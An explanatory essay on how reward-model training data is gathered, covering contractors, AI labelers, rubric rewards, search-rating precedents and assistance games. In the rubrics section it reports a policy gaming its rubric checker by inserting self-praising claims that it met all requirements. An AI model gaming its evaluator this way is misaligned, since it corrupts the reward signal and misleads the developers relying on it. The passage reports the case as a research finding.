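When people label the batches, old and new labels can contradict each other, which can't happen when one judge labels every batch. A reward model trained on all of the people's labels may learn a compromise that matches nobody's preferences. Meta mixed several organizations' labels and saw no harm, which is encouraging, but it published no comparison with a reward model trained only on its own data.

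A company could also keep the old answer pairs and have people or AI models judge them again under its current guidelines. The new labels would reflect the current standard, but the answers would still be the old ones.

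## AI models as labelers working from written guidelines

The software that trains a reward model on prompts, outputs and choices works the same way whether people or language models made the choices. A company can therefore replace contractors with AI labelers, which are language models that read the guidelines and two outputs and pick the better one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their AI labelers the same guidelines as their human labelers, except that they removed the sentences about using AI tools and, for models that couldn't browse the web, the sentences about searching it.

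| Part of the workflow | With contractors | With AI labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Labelers study them | Engineers put them in the prompt |
| Test items | Benchmark tasks with trusted answers | Comparisons that people have verified |
| Agreement checks | Among labelers, or with researchers | Between the model and people |
| Stored data | Prompt, outputs and choice | The same |
| Recruitment | Screening and training people | Choosing a model and testing prompts |
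| Shifts and waiting | Minutes to weeks | Almost none |

AI labelers also need checks. A model may favor whichever output comes first, so in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had their AI labeler judge each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. The Skywork researchers shuffled the order, asked each model several times, and combined several models' answers to reduce the influence of any one model's bias.

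### Fresh labels without the wait

In OpenAI's 2019 project, each human label took about 30 minutes to come back. Guo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, removed this delay by using an AI labeler. At each training step, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, a larger model chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice with DPO. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, and the labeler was the large version, PaLM 2-L.

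The policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, which used about 256,000 samples. Waiting 30 minutes per update for people to label the samples would have added about six weeks.

Guo and colleagues compared this online method with offline DPO, which trained on the stored human labels from OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's conversations. Human raters judged the results:

| Task | Online policy won | Tie | Offline policy won |
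|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online policy had both newer answers and a different labeler, so these results don't show which of the two helped. Tests with smaller labelers suggest that the labeler mattered a great deal. On summaries judged by Google's Gemini Pro, the online policy with PaLM 2-L as its labeler beat the offline policy, which used older labels from people, 82% of the time. The rate was 47% with a small labeler and 36% with one the same size as the policy, so new labels from these weaker models were no better than the older human labels.

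Another test is better evidence that freshness matters. One policy wrote new answers during training, which were ranked by a fixed reward model that had been trained earlier on AI labels. This policy won less than 30% of the time against one whose answers PaLM 2-L labeled directly. Guo and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, although PaLM 2-L may also have been a better judge.

In a four-way comparison of summaries, human raters preferred the online policy 58% of the time and offline DPO 7% of the time. They preferred the policy trained against a fixed reward model fitted to human labels 6% of the time, and the one whose fixed reward model was fitted to AI labels 3% of the time. The rest were ties. The online policy wrote longer summaries, which raters often like, but it also scored higher among summaries of similar length.

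AI labelers also make the guidelines easier to change, because no new human labels are needed. Guo and colleagues edited the labeler's prompt and trained the policy again. When they asked the labeler to prefer "helpful and short" answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to 90, and "helpful and very short" reduced it to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and then 3.26.

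### How Skywork combined people and models

The Skywork researchers began with 40 million comparisons that other teams had published. Over 99% of them contained prompts or answers written by models. In an early experiment, adding 12 million of these comparisons, unchecked, to a small starting set did not improve the reward model.

The team therefore used people to verify a small trusted set and AI labelers to check far more. Each round worked as follows:

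1. A model described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. It also wrote a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. People verified some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They could consult AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call the results "gold" labels.
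3. AI labelers judged many more pairs, with up to eight similar gold examples in the prompt. These are the "silver" labels.
4. Engineers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
5. A program found new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes and sent them to the AI labelers.

The number of new pairs depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people had verified:

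k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8 × (1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model got a pair wrong, the program fetched eight similar ones. If it was right but gave the correct choice only a 60% chance, the program fetched four, and at 95% it fetched one. Most of the new labeling therefore went to the kinds of comparison where the reward model was wrong or had low confidence.

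After eight rounds, the team had covered about a million pairs. It then sorted the remaining tens of millions without further human labeling, using the AI labelers, the best reward model so far, and another reward model trained only on gold labels. It kept 26 million pairs in total. The best reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven tests, and adding some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised this to 88.6. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the automatic process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

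Fewer than 20 trained labelers, with help from some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. This suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the final dataset. The researchers say only that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. At their estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the work would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000, but some of the researchers labeled without pay.

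### What the human checking added

Liu and colleagues tested three ways of having people check the data in the first round, and measured the average score of the resulting reward model:

| What people had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description and guideline | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

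The human labelers worked on a different part of the data each time, and differences between the parts alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from labelers without guidelines or tools could therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is probably real. In a separate test, AI labelers working without human examples added only 0.1 points.

The difference grew over the eight rounds:

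| Round | Original labels | Checked by AI alone | Checked by people and AI | Checked by people and AI, with wrong labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing labels hardly helped the AI-only version, which reached 74.5 in the last round. That version also used reward models from the human-guided process, so people may have contributed more than the table shows.

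However, the early AI labelers included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models. The researchers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on a large scale. When all their AI labelers, including newer ones, voted on the answers, the combined votes averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, about the same as the reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. Better labelers might therefore need much less human guidance than these experiments suggest.

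### Rubrics

Experts can also write down what a good answer needs and have a model check answers against that list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria, written in ordinary language, for judging the answer to a given prompt. As *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes, a model gives a yes or no for each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. The criteria may carry different weights.

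*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Experts from the vendor Surge wrote 1,645 test prompts and a rubric for each, with about 7.6 criteria on average. They kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

In one of Meta's examples, a user wants hiking suggestions for the Ozarks. The expert's seven criteria include recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest, and putting each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. One answer's headers were only bold, but it met the other six criteria. Meta's training gave a reward of 1 if an answer met all the criteria and 0 otherwise, so this answer would have received 0. With partial credit, it would have received 6/7, or about 0.86.

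The strict rule worked better, with a final test score of 58.1% compared with 53.6% for partial credit. This is partly because the test itself counts an answer only if it meets every criterion.

Experts couldn't write a rubric for every training prompt, so Meta trained one model to write them and another to check answers against them. The rubric writer learned from thousands of expert rubrics. For the checker, Surge's experts marked answers yes or no on each criterion and explained why. He et al. measured the checker's agreement with experts by its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Training raised the checker's score from 0.515 to 0.728, slightly above the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini.

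The policy still learned to exploit the checker by adding phrases such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, which the checker sometimes accepted as true. Meta added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no such odd text and that its last sentence be complete. He et al. report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

Rubric training raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on Meta's test from 51.4% to 58.1%. The gains on two public tests were smaller, from 37.4 to 40.3 on one and from 89.9 to 90.0 on the other. Because He and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, their results don't show whether spending the same money on human comparisons would have worked better.

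Stored rubrics probably stay useful longer than stored comparisons, because a program can still check a new model's answers against a criterion such as "lists five to eight hikes." *Autorubric* (2026) reused 402 of Meta's prompts and their rubrics to train a small Qwen model. Using a Google model to check the answers over 50 training steps cost about $12. Style and format improved most, but the trained model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

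Medical researchers reuse rubrics too. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria for judging the answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 of these criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results.

A rubric only works for the prompts it covers, and expert-written ones are scarce. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) therefore had models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers in medicine and science. If a rubric leaves out something important, the model being trained gets no reward for including it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* addresses this by having a model compare pairs of answers during training and add criteria for the differences it finds.

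### How well models match people

AI labelers can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On a test of human preferences at Skywork, GPT-4o matched people's choices 74.3% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, though on different comparisons. Training results were also similar in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where human raters gave an average score of 3.41 to a policy trained with the smallest AI labeler and 3.38 to one trained by RLHF on human labels. The AI-labeled policy had the advantage of training on fresh answers, so the similar scores don't prove that the labels were equally good.

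Skywork's researchers also relabeled their gold set in several ways and measured agreement with the original gold labels:

| Who labeled | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

AI alone did worse than people, especially on subjective questions. The comparison favored the combined methods because the people who made the gold labels had also used AI tools. However, the researchers found models more efficient and reliable than their human labelers for mathematics and code, where the labelers often weren't experts.

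Comparisons with physicians give mixed results. On HealthBench, physicians marked whether answers met certain criteria, and researchers scored agreement with an F1 averaged over "met" and "not met". *MeditronFO* (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on 3,671 conversations, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), models scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 cases from the same source, while physicians scored 0.728. The larger sample is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a good model can match a typical physician on this task. It doesn't show that a model can detect rare errors that only a specialist would, because the score treats all disagreements alike.

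Average agreement can also hide a consistent bias. For all 11 models tested in *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge trained to match physicians. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria for specific cases but stricter on general ones, so researchers couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed amount.

Unrelated mistakes by many human labelers tend to cancel out over a large dataset. A single model labeling the whole dataset repeats its bias throughout, and a policy trained on those labels can learn to exploit it. Using several models helps only where their biases differ, which is a reason to keep some human labels outside the automated process.

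### What companies still buy from people

Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which describes the model's training and safety, that it hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It repeats this in the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. People therefore still choose between answers to improve Anthropic's models, test whether the models behave safely, and try to make them misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic listed data from labeling services and paid contractors among the training data for Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

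Anthropic also uses AI judgments. It publishes a constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to follow. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it in training to create data and rank responses. The two system cards don't give the number of human comparisons or explain whether those comparisons are used to train reward models, test finished models, or both.

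Human comparisons are also useful when experts can list what matters but not how much each item should count. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people read pairs of long research reports, chose the better report in each pair and wrote down their main reason. The guidelines named four qualities to consider but gave them no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to record how people balance these qualities on different questions. The researchers then used the choices to train a model that writes rubrics.

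## Companies' earlier data work, and what assistance games would have required

Companies paid people to compare outputs long before they trained chatbots. By 2017, search engines, image datasets and self-driving cars all depended on paid human judgments, and the work already had written guidelines, quality checks and outside firms that employed the workers. Batch preference labeling may have spread because it suited this existing way of working and assistance games did not. This explains well why companies chose batches over live labeling, but much less well why they neglected assistance games, which had other problems.

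### Search raters, image labels and self-driving cars

Outside vendors employ about 16,000 people to rate Google's search results, according to an overview of Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). That is about 400 times the number of labelers who worked on InstructGPT. The raters together speak more than 80 languages, and about 7,000 of them are in North America.

A rating job starts with a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches. In a side-by-side task, the rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed change to the search engine and one without, and explains which set is better. Raters also grade individual results. If someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman", a page about the Turkish city of Batman gets the lowest grade, because almost nobody there would be looking for it.

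AI companies later used many of the same methods. Google's raters have to pass a test on the guidelines and apply the standards of the place where they live, not their own opinions. Pages about health or money have to meet a higher standard, much as high-stakes tasks did in InstructGPT's final evaluation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reports an update that took the guidelines from 170 pages to 181, whereas the 2017 instructions for robots and Atari games filled about two. Google's staffing figures date from 2023, but the company had published the full guidelines by 2015, so the practice was public before the Atari experiments.

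Google uses the ratings mainly to evaluate changes to its search engine. Google says they "do not directly impact ranking", and people couldn't rate trillions of changing pages anyway. But according to the overview, the ratings also give Google's systems positive and negative examples that help them improve, which is closer to how a reward model uses comparisons.

Image labeling was simpler work on a larger scale. In 2009, Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet, which had 3.2 million pictures in more than 5,000 categories. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website Anthropic later used, to confirm that each picture matched its category. Several people voted on each picture, and difficult categories needed more votes because, for example, fewer people can recognize a Burmese cat than a cat.

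Self-driving cars created demand for data-labeling vendors. Scale AI's early customers included companies that needed labels on camera images and laser scans of streets. For nuScenes, a public driving dataset from 2019, Scale's labelers drew about 1.4 million three-dimensional boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Scale usually put several people on each task, which worked well here because a second worker can see whether a box fits a car.

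| Work | One item | Who did it | Main quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ratings | One result, or two sets of results | Vendors' employees | A test on the guidelines |
| ImageNet | A picture and a category | Online workers paid per task | Several votes per picture |
| Self-driving cars | An object in an image or scan | Vendors' labelers | Review by other workers |
| Preference labels | Two or more outputs | Freelancers and vendors' labelers | Agreement rates, shared questions and benchmark tasks |

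This history shows that an industry was ready to sell preference labels, but not that AI laboratories were already organized to use them. OpenAI had to build its own labeling website in 2020, write its guidelines from scratch and hold video calls with freelancers. Search ratings were the closest precedent, because image labels usually have a right answer and preferences often don't.

### From ranking pages to scoring answers

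The mathematics of reward models also came partly from search. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach was developed in earlier work on learning to rank, which trains a model on examples to put items in order. Search researchers had trained such models on raters' judgments and on records of which results people clicked.

RankNet, which Microsoft researchers published in 2005, gave each page a score for a given search and used the Bradley-Terry curve to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. The reward models of the InstructGPT era did the same, with a prompt in place of the search and two answers in place of the two pages.

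Preference labeling therefore resembles search rating partly because it inherited a method built for comparing pairs of search results. That method needs records in a similar form, which vendors already knew how to produce. But researchers could have taken the method from the technical literature without thinking about vendors, so its origin in search doesn't show that they chose it because it was convenient for managers.

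### When asking is the best move

In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ (theta) that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what the person does. The best pair of policies maximizes:

expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)

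Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the machine, and R is their shared reward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

In the paper's example, a machine can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The machine's best guess for θ is 0.5, so making 90 of one item has an expected value of 45. Making 50 of each is always worth 50, so a machine that can't learn more about θ should do that.

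Suppose, as an addition to the example, that the machine can first ask "Paperclips or staples?" and that the interruption subtracts 5 points from the value to the person. If the answer is "paperclips", θ must be above 0.5, and its average becomes 0.75. Making 90 paperclips is then worth 67.5 points on average, or 62.5 after the interruption. The same calculation applies to staples, so asking beats the safe mixture by 12.5 points. Asking would still be better if the interruption subtracted anything less than 17.5 points.

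If the person is distracted and gives the wrong answer a third of the time, the machine should estimate θ at about 0.58 after hearing "paperclips". Then 90 paperclips are worth 52.5, or 47.5 after subtracting 5 for the interruption, so the machine should now make the mixture without asking. The right decision depends on how the person behaves as well as what they want, so the machine needs a human model, which predicts what people do for each possible goal.

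People can also adapt to the machine. In the original version of the example, the person first makes two items while the machine watches. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00. But if they make two staples, the machine will conclude that they want staples and make 90, which are worth 45.9. If they make one of each, it will make the mixture, which is worth 50. They should therefore give up 0.02 points at first to send a better signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making one of each is the best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

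RLHF handles the office-supplies problem differently. If labelers with evenly spread preferences compared the machine's three options, about 56% would choose the mixture over 90 paperclips, and the same share would choose it over 90 staples. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score the mixture highest, so the policy would make it for everybody. Labelers could also judge a question as one of the outputs, but they would have to account for the value of a later answer they hadn't seen. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that judging one reply at a time discourages assistants from asking questions.

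Researchers can also train a model to ask questions without solving an assistance game. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), at Georgia Tech and Meta, used a variant of DPO to train a household assistant to ask people about their preferences. A student model learned to follow the actions of a teacher model that had extra information, or to ask a question when it needed to know more.

### Building houses in Minecraft

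In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to a much larger problem, in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types, counting air. This allows more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each wrong one loses a point, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

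The researchers first tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them and did almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and added a separate training signal for placing correct blocks, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, and its neural network makes four predictions:

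1. Which action the assistant should take.
2. How much reward to expect from the current position.
3. Which type of block belongs at each location.
4. What the person will do next.

A search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks its simulated partner placed or broke from 200 to 158.

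That partner was a human model, since training took far too many games for real people to play. To create it, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers tried eight human models, including these:

| Builder | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
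|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to earn reward with PPO | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Model that imitates the recordings | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Model that imitates and plans ahead | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| The recorded people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained model built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The imitating model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. The researchers trained the final assistant with the third model, whose pace was close to a person's.

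They then tested the assistant with 16 new people, who each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert. Participants rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the expert averaged 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

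This was a small study of one task, and it didn't include RLHF. The researchers thought RLHF would be hard to apply because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody can say whether a step left is better than a step up. The objection is fair for single actions, but the contractors in 2017 had compared clips of one or two seconds, in which a robot also makes many small movements. Labelers might have been able to compare longer clips of an assistant at work, though it is unknown whether that would have produced a better assistant.

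### What each method needs from a manager

Someone who runs a data operation has to divide the work, schedule it, pay for it, check it and store the results. On most of these points batch labeling is easier, though the gap is smaller than it first appears:

| What the manager needs | Batch preference labeling | An assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items | Each comparison can go to a different person | Moves within a session depend on each other, but sessions are separate |
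| Tolerance for delay | Labels can arrive weeks later | A live partner has to respond at once; a simulated one needs no people |
| A unit to buy | A comparison | A recorded session |
| Parts to debug alone | The reward model, tested on unused labels | The human model, tested on unused recordings |
| Data that outlives the run | Comparisons of fixed outputs | Recordings, if people behave similarly with the next assistant |

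The clearest advantage of comparisons is that they are independent of each other. A vendor can give 10,000 comparisons to 100 people in any order, and if one person works carelessly, it can discard that person's answers and buy new ones. In a building session, each move makes sense only after the earlier ones. The same is true of the turns in a chat, but Anthropic and Meta still bought chats of several turns in weekly batches. A manager can likewise treat a whole building session as one item.

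Delay matters less in interactive training than the name implies. The AssistanceZero researchers first collected their recordings, then fitted the human model, and then trained the assistant in simulation. In RLHF terms, this is offline collection. Real people almost finished a house in 20 minutes, so the 18 sessions amount to roughly six hours of building, plus about three hours from the expert helper. By comparison, contractors spent about five hours labeling a single Atari game in 2017. Assistance games can therefore run on a small amount of stored human data, at least for a narrow task.

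Vendors could also supply people during a training run, as Scale did for OpenAI in 2019, so a laboratory that wanted people to work alongside an assistant could have hired them through a vendor.

Price is harder to compare. A customer can get quotes from several vendors for comparisons of chatbot answers, and Meta's comparisons may have cost around $18 each. The Minecraft researchers paid each participant in their final study a flat $20. There was no established market for recordings of people pursuing hidden goals, but the market for comparisons also emerged only once laboratories started buying them.

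Debugging is a more serious problem. Engineers can test a reward model by checking how often it correctly predicts labels it hasn't seen. They can test a human model similarly, but in the Minecraft experiments the model that predicted individual actions best wasn't the one that built at a human pace. The researchers had to train a separate assistant with each of the eight human models and pair every assistant with every model to find out which worked. A reward model can mislead engineers too, as Rahtz found when rebuilding the 2017 system, but the usual first test requires no further training.

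Stored recordings may also go out of date in a way that comparisons don't, because people may act differently once they have a better assistant. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, a model fitted only to people building alone predicted people working with the expert almost as well, with a cross-entropy of 2.15 compared with 2.11 (lower is better). Recordings may therefore stay useful in Minecraft, where a person mostly follows a blueprint. In a conversation, each message responds to the last one, so recordings made with an old assistant would probably be less useful for predicting how people act with a new one.

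### Assistance games were hard to compute

A simpler explanation for the neglect of assistance games is that nobody could solve a useful one in time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that their game can be converted into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of decision problem in which some facts are hidden. This helps in theory, but the POMDP can be enormous because each move has to specify what the person would do for every possible goal. With three actions, there are 3^10, or 59,049, such plans for ten goals and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

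*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to avoid this growth by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. The method also allowed for people who don't act perfectly rationally. It made larger problems solvable, but they were still tiny compared with language.

Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as an intern at Berkeley in 2017, describes the difficulty in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026). Chan's project concerned people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying durian for the first time. Writing down a first version of the game took less than a week. Finding the best policy was harder, because the machine had to track what the person might currently believe. Chan eventually trained a neural network to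 do it, in problems with five simple simulated humans. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models, and that the theory wasn't very fruitful either.

The dates support Chan. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on preferences in 2019 and released InstructGPT in 2022, when published assistance games still had around ten possible goals. In 2020, a manager who wanted better summaries could train a model on preferences, but assistance games couldn't yet represent the task. Organizational convenience therefore couldn't have decided between the two methods, because only one was available.

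University researchers are a useful comparison because they had no vendor contracts to protect or weekly schedule to keep. If assistance games had failed mainly because they didn't suit companies, they would probably have done well in universities, but Chan reports that people have largely stopped studying such models of reward learning. The comparison is imperfect, since academics can reuse released preference datasets and so have some of the same incentives as companies, but it still favors the technical explanation.

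### Human models and pretrained models

Computation wasn't the only technical obstacle. In a 2022 forum discussion, *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one commenter who liked the approach objected that researchers had no satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what they do. A machine with the wrong model of people may draw the wrong conclusion from clear behavior, however much computing power it has. In the office-supplies game, a person with θ = 0.9 who makes one of each item out of habit will get 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

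RLHF also relies on a model of people, the Bradley-Terry formula, but the formula covers only choices between two responses. A human model for an assistance game has to predict explanations, corrections, silence and everything else a person might do.

Pretrained language models widened the gap between RLHF and assistance games. In RLHF, the pretrained model could already write, so the labels only had to show which writing people preferred. Assistance games had no equivalent starting point. An assistant in such a game has to track several possible goals and narrow them down, and engineers didn't know how to make a pretrained network do this internally. Training shapes how a network behaves on its training examples, but many different internal procedures can produce the same behavior.

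AssistanceZero avoids the problem by having its network output a probability for every block. This works because a house can be represented as a grid, but nobody has a similar representation for everything a person might want from a conversation.

Language models may now remove some of these obstacles. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting written task descriptions, having one language model play a person who wants a task done, and having another judge whether the assistant succeeded. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the code has to pass. In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

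If assistance games now spread, that won't show which explanation was right, because using a simulated person solves both the modeling problem and the staffing problem. AI labelers similarly removed most of the waiting from preference labeling.

### What the laboratories said about their reasons

The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI's move to batches. Its researchers gave up live labeling because it made their system complex and hard to debug and check, and Stiennon and colleagues said they had moved to large batches and closer contact with labelers "to improve human data quality". The researchers stated these organizational reasons themselves, and the comparison is unusually clean because OpenAI kept the same basic method and changed how it collected labels.

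No laboratory seems to have made a comparable public statement about why it didn't pursue full assistance games, or to have cited vendors or schedules as a reason. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers knew about assistance games, since the 2017 paper called its method a special case of them. Large companies also did some research in this direction. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) at Google objected to collecting rewards and demonstrations before training, when people know least about what would help the machine.

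In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano explains why OpenAI began work on RLHF, mostly in terms of research strategy. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He wanted to show that the simplest version worked, so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising models on tasks people can't easily judge. He had considered using only synthetic feedback at first, but Dario Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

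If most experts thought human judgments were too expensive, then RLHF did not look like an obvious choice to them, even though thousands of people already worked as search raters. Christiano's account is a recollection by someone defending the work, and it covers only one laboratory. Organizational fit could still have mattered later, when companies were deciding how much to spend on a method that already worked. Christiano thinks other researchers would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that the most likely alternative was that cruder methods would have worked just as well.
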